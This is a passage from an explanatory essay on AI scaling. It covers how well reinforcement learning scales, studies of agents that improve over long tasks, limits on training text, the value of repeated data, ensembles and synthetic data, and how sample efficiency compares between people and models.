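Scaling up RL nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because companies had been using so little RL. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL uses 1% as much compute as its pretraining, so ten times as much RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once a company uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably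 not far behind. To increase Grok 4's RL compute a millionfold, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the one that housed them, and use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

Ord believes RL helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well. In the first reasoning models, RL improved performance somewhat when answer length was fixed, but reasoning for roughly 30 times as long improved it much more. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* (the version in Oxford University's archive), Ord concludes that most future gains from RL will require answers orders of magnitude longer, which raises the cost of every use.

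### Objections to the estimate

The most detailed reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), accepts that longer answers are often a more efficient way to improve results than more RL on tasks a model can already do with enough reasoning. But it is cautious about the factor of 10,000, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers.

The factor of a million is even less certain because it combines two rough exchange rates, and a small error in either would change it greatly. If RL needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference, instead of twice as many, the factor would be about 30,000.

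Ord also linked the poor scaling to the small amount of information that RL provides. A commenter on his essay, Jacob, pointed out that this can't be the whole explanation. If RL always got 10,000 times less information from its compute, every score would take 10,000 times as much compute to reach, but the next tenfold increase in compute would bring the same gain as before. The curve would shift to the right but stay just as steep. It would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

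Ord agreed, and suggested that lengthening attempts might be part of the cause. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. This alone would double the number of tenfold increases needed. Developers can limit this effect by controlling the length of attempts. Jacob also expected better training problems to help, and guessed that RL would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining. That is still a poor return, but it requires at least 100 times less compute than Ord's figure.

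Epoch AI expects RL itself to have improved since o1 and o3. When RL was a tiny part of the budget, OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient, and developers have since found better methods and more varied tasks. Epoch AI cites results from Khatri and colleagues in which the best method's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a common earlier method. An improvement of that size would make the slope for RL in the o1 charts match the slope for inference. But Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, whose methods aren't public, so it's unclear how much of the gain carries over.

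Newer models can also reach the same score with shorter answers. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score.

Another commenter objected that an exchange rate between RL and inference is meaningless for tasks a model can't do however long its answer is. GPT-5's performance levels off well above GPT-4's when both use a great deal of inference compute. Epoch AI likewise notes that RL has enabled models to do tasks that no amount of extra reasoning would have solved before. Ord doesn't dispute this, but replies that users still have to pay for the long answers those tasks require.

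A less gloomy reading of Ord's figures is that RL was a one-time boost on top of pretraining. A company can raise RL from 1% of its training budget to half only once. After that, RL can grow only as fast as the whole budget, and progress from RL should slow to match. Whether AI progress as a whole then slows depends on how much pretraining is still adding.

### Controlled studies of RL

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to study how RL scales when the base model and the problems stay the same. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others of the same kind. They found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

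accuracy = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the RL compute and *R*₀ is the starting accuracy. *A* is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply accuracy rises.

For their longest training run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. The curve put the ceiling on accuracy at 64.5%, whereas a power law fitted to the same data put it at 100%. According to the S-shaped curve, the model had made half of its possible gain after about 11,000 GPU-hours, 93% after 50,000 and 98% after 100,000, so ten times more compute would have added only the last 2%.

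The ceiling depends on the method, however. These are the results for Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, called ScaleRL, and for three variations on it:

| Set-up | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 |

The margin of error for the ceilings is about two percentage points. Longer attempts slowed progress at first but ended with a better result, which fits Ord's view that RL and longer reasoning work together. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. In earlier tests, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% just by calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision. A developer who sees RL levelling off may therefore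 have reached the limit of a particular recipe, and can't tell from the curve alone how much a better one would add.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining as well, using chess to keep the experiments practical. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on puzzles with known solutions.

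Each tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same amount to the success rate, as in OpenAI's charts. But models pretrained on more games started with higher success rates and gained more from each tenfold increase. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematical text. This makes it hard to set a fixed exchange rate between RL and pretraining, because more pretraining makes RL more effective.

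The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also changed with the budget. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, RL's best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, the base model was too weak to benefit much from RL, and at larger ones, further pretraining helped less. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for RL each follow a power law in training compute.

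RL can also reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. In the chess study, RL always improved first-attempt accuracy, but for the larger models it hardly changed the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on several benchmarks, especially in mathematics, where RL raised first-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. BoxNet was an exception, where RL on mathematics problems raised first-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

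To find out why, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies that the model used before and after RL. The average number of different strategies in its answers to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. RL makes the model use strategies that often work more frequently, which helps on most problems but hurts on those that need a rare one. But about 13% of its answers after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 answers sampled before RL. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster search. The base model might also have found that search in a larger sample, so this doesn't prove that RL taught it something new.

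### Agents that improve while they work

In *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance measured what AI agents gain from working on the same task for many hours. They built 134 tasks in software, science, mathematics, office work, optimization and games, each of which would take a human expert 57 hours on average. An agent can test its work as it goes and submit versions to a hidden grader, which returns a score or comments. ByteDance calls this learning from the environment, but the model's parameters don't change. The agent improves by using its notes, files and earlier feedback, so this is a use of inference compute, not RL.

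The researchers ran five models three times on each task and averaged the best scores so far, out of 100:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Every model did better with more time, but with diminishing returns. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well in 2 hours as GPT-5.4 did in 12.

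The averages follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, the same form as Khatri and colleagues' curve for RL. The fit is extremely close, and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within a point. Some of this accuracy is to be expected, because a best score so far can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps in each one. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. ByteDance's researchers also warn that the law can fail, for example where one obstacle blocks the rest of a task, and that the fitted ceiling may not be a true limit.

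They also ran a more useful test of whether agents build on experience or just get more chances to succeed by luck. On 17 tasks, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate 2-hour runs, keeping the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1. With good feedback, one long attempt can therefore score higher than the best of several short ones that take the same total time.

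The researchers also found that agents' "learning speed" doubles about every three months across successive models. They define it as the average gain in the first two hours, on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts were about equally good. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. The doubling can't continue for long on this measure, because scores stop at 100. Chen (2026), in *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, incorrectly reported that agents can double their speed every three months by interacting with real-world environments.

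### Whether results since then fit Ord's estimate

None of these studies directly tests the factor of 10,000 or the factor of a million. Khatri and colleagues checked their forecast over a doubling of compute. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such forecasts varies with the mix of training problems and the kind of task tested. Ord extends a trend over six tenfold increases.

The studies support his more general point that using more chips for RL brings steeply diminishing returns. With a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, accuracy levels off, so returns eventually become even worse than his straight line implies. But the studies also show that developers can raise the level accuracy reaches with better methods, longer attempts and better base models. A calculation that varies only RL compute omits these gains.

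Developments at the companies point to the same conclusion. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the best available, on budgets that could not accommodate enormous increases in RL once it was a large part of the total. Better methods must therefore account for much of the improvement. This is compatible with Ord's doubts about the value of extra chips, but it weakens his conclusion that further gains from RL must come mostly from longer answers.

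If METR's researchers are right that OpenAI's gains have shifted from better use of long answers toward better prediction, Ord's account fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026. He expected compute scaling to weaken mostly from 2027 onward, so the record scores of late 2026 don't refute him. His figure of a million is best read as a rough estimate for the RL methods of 2024 and early 2025, assuming nothing else improves. An AI company could give a better estimate by publishing the o1 charts again for a current model, this time with numbers on the horizontal axes.

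## Training on a limited stock of text

Pretraining needs both text and chips, but people write text far more slowly than companies add chips. A developer who runs short of text can enlarge the model, repeat the text, change the training method or have a model write more. Each helps to some extent, but researchers have tried the most promising methods only on datasets thousands of times smaller than those used to train commercial models.

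### A floor that larger models can't remove

In DeepMind's formula, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*, the penalty for limited training text doesn't depend on the model's size. If the amount of text, *D*, stays fixed while the number of parameters, *N*, grows without limit, the size penalty shrinks to zero and the loss approaches

*E* + *B*/*D*^*b*

With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.892, compared with 1.974 for Chinchilla.

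Reaching that floor would remove about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss. With unlimited text, the same gain would take roughly 60 times Chinchilla's compute. The result is similar for other amounts of text, because the two penalties are about equal whenever a developer splits compute well between model size and training text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* calculates that, with 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model can bring gains equivalent to about another 100-fold increase in compute before progress levels off.

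More text lowers the floor. Ten times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on would cut the data penalty from 0.075 to 0.032, and 300 trillion tokens would cut it to 0.011. The last figure is extrapolated a very long way from a curve fitted to small models, but it suggests that a company with that much text would gain little from more of the same kind. The floor matters much more to someone with a few billion tokens of mathematics, or with text in a language that few people write online.

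### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that AI developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The 2024 revision moved the date to 2028. In the meantime, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same text several times with little harm.

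The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These are the resulting totals, with rougher figures for other sources:

| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| All pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
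| The whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | – |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | – |

Much of this text is too low in quality to help with training. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text, and that training on the usable part repeatedly can be as helpful as having up to five times as much of it. Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

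The largest training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a single training run would need the whole stock of text in about 2028, with an uncertainty range of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, would use it all sooner.

Ilya Sutskever said that the world had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk said that AI companies had exhausted all human data for training. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects this framing and points out that almost all of these companies' models were developed on data from the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, but that adding all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Training on people's messages would also gravely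 violate their privacy, and rival companies control different parts of the text.

Paying people to write doesn't solve the shortage of text either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

By late 2026, some leading models still seemed well short of the limit. Most of Anthropic's models that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 41 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter. Both are small fractions of the 300-trillion-token stock. These estimates are rough because Anthropic hasn't published the size of its training sets and its models may use a different ratio.

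*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes raw text as abundant but high-quality data as the bottleneck. Developers now filter web pages aggressively and train on the best parts more than once. In mathematics, code and less common languages, a company may have far more compute than it can use on the available text. After filtering, one public web collection contains only about 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

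Text is also likely to become scarcer relative to compute over the long term. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If parameters and text grow in equal proportion, four times the compute requires twice the text. Over five years at these rates, compute would grow about 1,000-fold and the text needed 32-fold, but web text would grow only 16%. Ord thinks growth in pretraining compute has since slowed, which would give developers more time.

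### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much a model gains from reading the same text again. They assumed that each repeat is worth a little less than the one before, which led them to this formula:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first. *D*′ is the effective amount of text, meaning the amount of fresh text that would do the model as much good. The constant *R*\* sets how slowly repeats lose their value, and the researchers' experiments put it at about 15. That gives the following values:

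| Passes through the text | Worth, as a multiple of the unique text | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.59 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.48 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.89 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.00 | 0 |

Four passes through 100 billion tokens are therefore worth about 372 billion fresh tokens, and endless passes are worth 1.6 trillion. To predict the loss, you replace *D* with *D*′ in DeepMind's formula. (Muennighoff and colleagues discount excess parameters in the same way.) With the corrected exponent of 0.366, endless repetition would remove about 64% of the data penalty, leaving a lower floor on the loss.

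There is strong evidence that repeating training text a few times works almost as well as using new text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters. One of the largest made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks also hardly changed with up to four passes.

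"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" found that replacing half of the prose in a training set with Python code did not harm performance on language tasks, although replacing more did. A developer could therefore double a collection of prose by adding an equal amount of code, then train on it four times, for roughly eight times as many useful tokens.

The figure of 16 for endless repetition is much less reliable. A model that sees the same text too often gets worse at predicting other text. This happened to some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models, including ones trained for 44 epochs, but their formula can't produce a rising loss. They expected that developers could prevent the rise by restraining the model during training.

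It is also uncertain whether one constant applies to every collection. In lecture slides from April 2026, Lyu asks whether the value of repetition is independent of the amount of unique text. The slides present *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, a theoretical paper that reaches the conclusion in its title for a much simpler kind of model. If language models behave the same way, results from small collections understate what a large company can gain from repetition.

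### Getting more from 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, which is enough for only 10 million parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

Kim and colleagues began with the standard recipe of repeating the text, enlarging the model and tuning the learning rate, but it soon stopped working. After too many passes through the text, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model on new text began to rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. This is overfitting, in which a model memorizes accidental details of its training text, such as the name that happened to follow a certain phrase, and so predicts new text worse. The best loss they reached this way was about 3.75.

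Much stronger weight decay fixed the problem. Weight decay is an old technique that shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps moving it away from zero, so the model retains recurring patterns more easily than patterns that appeared only once. Developers usually set the strength to 0.1. The best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest.

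With these settings, larger models always did better. The loss followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02, with *N* in billions of parameters, so doubling the size of the model roughly halved the gap between its loss and 3.43. By this curve, no single model trained on the 200 million tokens would reach a loss below 3.43, however large.

Kim and colleagues got below the 3.43 limit for a single model with an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models, whose predictions they averaged. They trained each model on the same text, but with different random starting parameters and the text in a different order. One explanation, from a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that text often contains several clues to the next word, and a single model tends to learn one and neglect the rest, while separately trained models learn different ones. Consistent with this, large ensembles worked best when each member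 overfitted slightly.

The table shows the lowest loss for each method, and how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to match it:

| Method | Lowest loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 | – |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

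(Better settings for the individual models lowered the 3.34 to 3.27.)

The last three rows are extrapolations, since nobody can train an infinitely large model. To get 3.17, Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of up to five models at each of four model sizes. For each size, they extrapolated to an ensemble of infinitely many models, then used those four results to extrapolate to infinitely large models. The data savings from the models they trained were smaller but still considerable, at 2.09-fold for one model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75-fold for an ensemble of five such models.

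Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a saving of at least fivefold each time. The fitted curves for the three recipes had similar exponents and floors, which implies the saving would continue at any scale. But Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, about 9,000 times as many as the largest collection in these experiments. The researchers also warn that curves fitted to other curves are bound to be noisy.

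The savings also take far more compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes through the text, as the researchers' rule for ensembles suggests, together they used about 11,000 times as much compute as the 20-to-1 rule gives for 200 million tokens. A company couldn't afford that multiple for trillions of tokens, but it might be able to for a small, valuable collection, where extra compute is easier to get than extra text.

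Even the full 5.17-fold saving would only postpone a general shortage of text, by about two years and four months if the need for text doubles each year.

### Distillation and a test on mathematics

An ensemble of eight models costs eight times as much to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this cost through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another:

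1. They trained eight models of 300 million parameters on the 200 million tokens. Together, these had a loss of 3.32.
2. They had the ensemble generate new text without any prompt.
3. They trained a fresh model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original and generated text.

The new model's loss was 3.36, versus 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained only on the original text. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage while needing an eighth of the compute to run. Its loss was also lower than the 3.43 that the fitted curve gives for an infinitely large single model.

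The improvements carried over to simple question-answering benchmarks, where the best ensemble outscored the best model from the standard recipe by 9% on average. Kim and colleagues then tried a more practical case. They took Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, which had already finished pretraining, and trained it further on mathematical web text. Other researchers had assembled 73 billion tokens for this purpose, but Kim and colleagues used only 4 billion. These are the average scores on three mathematics benchmarks:

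| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with repeated passes | 35.8% |
| The same, ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble did better than a model trained on all 73 billion tokens, which Kim and colleagues count as a 17.5-fold data saving. The comparison favours the ensemble, because the other model kept its original settings and might also have improved with better ones. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens by almost four points. Strong weight decay helped in the other experiments but not in this one. The abstract of the version published at ICLR in 2026 omits the 17.5-fold figure but keeps the 5.17-fold one.

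### Larger models or more repetition

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised developers with limited text to put most extra compute into more epochs. In May 2026, Lovelace and colleagues gave the opposite advice, based on hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 epochs. Their simplest formula counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, but adds a penalty for overfitting:

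*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/(*U* × (1 + *R*))^*b* + *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

The fourth term grows with the number of repeats, *R*, and with parameters per unique token, *N*/*U*. The constant *P* measures how prone a training method is to overfitting. Another pass helps only while it lowers the third term by more than it raises the fourth, so at some point a developer should stop repeating the data. A more elaborate version, in which each repeat does more damage than the last, fitted the results better.

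Lovelace and colleagues used the elaborate version to choose a model size and number of epochs, and compared the result with the choices that the two older formulas would lead to. In this test, each model had 500 million unique tokens. The table gives the perplexity on fresh text, where lower is better:

| Formula used to choose | At 10¹⁹ FLOP | At 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's | 18.95 | 20.44 |
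| Muennighoff and colleagues' | 18.65 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues' | 18.48 | 17.73 |

The models chosen with the older formulas got worse when the compute was doubled. At the larger budget, DeepMind's formula gave a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs, and Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gave one with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs. Lovelace and colleagues' formula gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for only three epochs.

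They traced the disagreement to the basic constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from DeepMind's training runs instead of fitting to their own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the team's single-epoch runs, while refitted ones explained 99%. With the refitted constants, the two analyses agree.

The best plan also depends on weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced *P* by about 70%, so repeating text does much less harm. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice at the usual setting of 0.1 was 3 billion parameters and two epochs, which gave a perplexity of 23.13. At 1.0, it was 1 billion parameters and six epochs, which gave 20.34. But strong weight decay raised the loss when models trained on their text only once, so a developer with plenty of fresh text has no reason to use it.

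A month later, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, took a different approach. Lovelace and colleagues predict the loss for a given number of epochs. Xu and colleagues predict the best loss a developer can get from a given model size and amount of unique text, after tuning the epochs, learning rate and weight decay. Their formula, SoftQ, is

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*r* + *B*/*U*^(*r*/(1+*a*)))^(*a*/*r*)

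Here *r* controls how sharply the limit on performance shifts from model size to text. Model size and text appear inside the same brackets, so the benefit of increasing one depends on the other, unlike in DeepMind's formula. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens helped large models more than small ones, which makes sense because a small model can't learn everything in the extra text.

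Xu and colleagues fitted several formulas to results from 100, 200 and 300 million tokens and used them to predict the results for 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for DeepMind's formula. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' results best.

SoftQ and the curves from Kim and colleagues both fit small collections of text well, but their predictions differ widely at commercial scale. For an infinitely large model, SoftQ's loss approaches 0.31 as the amount of text grows, whereas Kim and colleagues' curves approach 1.89 to 1.96. Extrapolated to 15 trillion tokens, SoftQ gives a loss of about 1.0, and Kim and colleagues' curve for strong weight decay gives about 2.0. Differences in how the two groups split text into tokens are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so neither curve can be used to determine how much loss a company with trillions of tokens could still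 remove.

Both 2026 papers found that the effect of repeating data depends on model size, and that the usual weight decay is too weak when data is repeated many times. Their experiments used at most a few billion parameters and 6 billion unique tokens.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model is trained by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text and having the model predict them from the tokens before and after. A second pass through the text gives it new prediction tasks because different tokens are hidden, whereas an ordinary language model repeats the same tasks.

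Diffusion models could get more value from repeated text than autoregressive models, the ordinary kind that predict one token after another. Prabhudesai and colleagues argued for this in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). They used Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to compare how much each kind of model gains from repeated text, and found that diffusion models reached a lower loss when unique text was scarce.

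Xu and colleagues suspected that the ordinary models had lost because their weight decay was too weak. They trained both kinds with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model did clearly better, as in the earlier work. Strong weight decay helped both models, but it helped the ordinary model more and eliminated the difference. The results were also close at two other model sizes. Xu and colleagues don't conclude that ordinary models are better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss. They also tuned weight decay for the ordinary models and reused those values for the diffusion models.

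Hiding tokens during training can still help an ordinary model. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with random gaps. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of text, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, even with strong weight decay already in use. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, though each step takes more compute. The score on a set of yes-or-no questions also rose, from 45% to 55%, but guessing gets 50%, so the loss is better evidence of the benefit.

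### What synthetic text can add

AI models can write far more than people can. OpenAI's models reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues compare this to the total number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. If model-written text were as good as human text for training, it would end the shortage of training data.

The main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original text. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A second model trained only on those documents could never learn it, and neither could any later model in the chain. Rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first.

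In this example, the developer could prevent the loss by keeping the original documents in the mixture. Studies that found collapse often differ from those that didn't in whether they kept the original text. Shumailov and colleagues, who made the problem well known, found that models lose information when each generation trains on the previous one's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding synthetic text to the real text, instead of replacing the real text with it, avoids collapse.

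In Kim and colleagues' experiments, mixing in synthetic text even made models better. In one, a single model with 300 million parameters, trained only on the original 200 million tokens, generated text for a new model of the same size. The new model's loss was clearly lower than its teacher's and about equal to the 3.43 limit for an infinitely large model without synthetic text. Kim and colleagues suggest that the new model in effect forms an ensemble with its teacher, combining what the teacher learned from the original text with what the new model learns from the same text. They tried only one round, so the result doesn't show that a developer could repeat the process many times.

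Synthetic text of this kind helps a model learn more from the text a developer already has, but it can't add a fact that the original text neither states nor implies. If nobody has written down the result of a chemical reaction, a model can generate many plausible accounts of it, but they provide no evidence of the actual result. Rephrasing existing documents, which developers of some of the strongest open-weight models have adopted, has the same limit. A larger model can supply facts missing from a smaller model's training text, but someone first has to find the text to train the larger model.

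New information has to come from outside the model. In mathematics, programming and games, software can supply it by checking the model's answers. A developer can generate many solutions, keep the ones that pass the check and train on those, so the synthetic data can be better than the model's usual output. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing games against itself, with wins and losses determined by the rules. Its AlphaGeometry system learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

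Most other writing can't be checked this way. Software can't easily tell whether a historical explanation is right or a piece of advice is wise, and a model used to grade its own output may mark mistakes as correct. Villalobos and colleagues consider synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the shortage, but leave open whether it will work beyond subjects with easily checked answers. They suggest that models will eventually have to learn from experiments and other contact with the world to go beyond what people already know about it.

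## Why models need far more data than people

Children learn to talk from far less language than AI models are trained on. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) says that children can acquire language from less than 100 million words. It reports on a competition to train models on similarly small amounts of text, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) likens to what a person might encounter in their first 13 years. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, roughly 110,000 times the 100 million figure for children.

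Estimates of how many words people take in vary, but all are far smaller than the number models train on. For people who don't read, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) gives a lower bound of about 6 million words by age 5 and 30 million by age 20. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies suggesting that children process syntax like adults by age 5, after hearing about 50 million words.

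The ratio overstates the difference in learning ability, though, because Llama 3 also learned far more facts than any person knows. It used some of the extra text to learn about obscure towns, chemicals and programming languages. Grammar and everyday reasoning make a fairer comparison, since nearly every child masters them.

### What people have besides words

Children also learn from what they see. The optic nerves carry very roughly two megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, more than all of Llama 3's training text. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used a calculation like this to argue that text alone is too poor a source. But most of what the eyes take in is nearly the same from one moment to the next. People born blind also learn to speak and reason, though this shows only that sight isn't essential, since they still have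 touch, movement and other people to talk to.

Pictures haven't helped small language models much so far. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model trained on both text and captioned images scored 55.8 on language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best text-only model. This is weak evidence against the value of sight, because half of the words the image-trained model learned from were captions, and captioned photographs are very different from what a child sees.

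A child can also choose what to look at and ask questions, while a model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next. Some researchers have tried to imitate a child's progress by ordering the training text from simple to complex, but Bazin and colleagues report no consistent benefit. Choosing training material based on the model's predictions has had more effect. One of the 2025 winners, for example, trained its model more on words it predicted badly.

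People might also get extra practice from memory, if they learn again from events they recall. A commenter on the post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that someone thinking about yesterday is mostly not paying attention to today, so recall replaces new experience rather than adding to it.

Evolution is harder to dismiss as a reason people need less data. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. The largest Llama 3 model takes up about 800 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have given people anything like a trained model's store of facts, but it could have given them a good way of learning and some useful assumptions about objects, space and other people.

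It also gave them large brains, with something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. Larger models learn more from the same text, but DeepMind's formula suggests that size can explain only a small part of the roughly 100,000-fold gap. With the corrected constants, even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh of Chinchilla's text to match its loss. Kim and colleagues estimated a fivefold saving from larger models and ensembles, which would also leave most of the gap.

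### Results from the BabyLM Challenge

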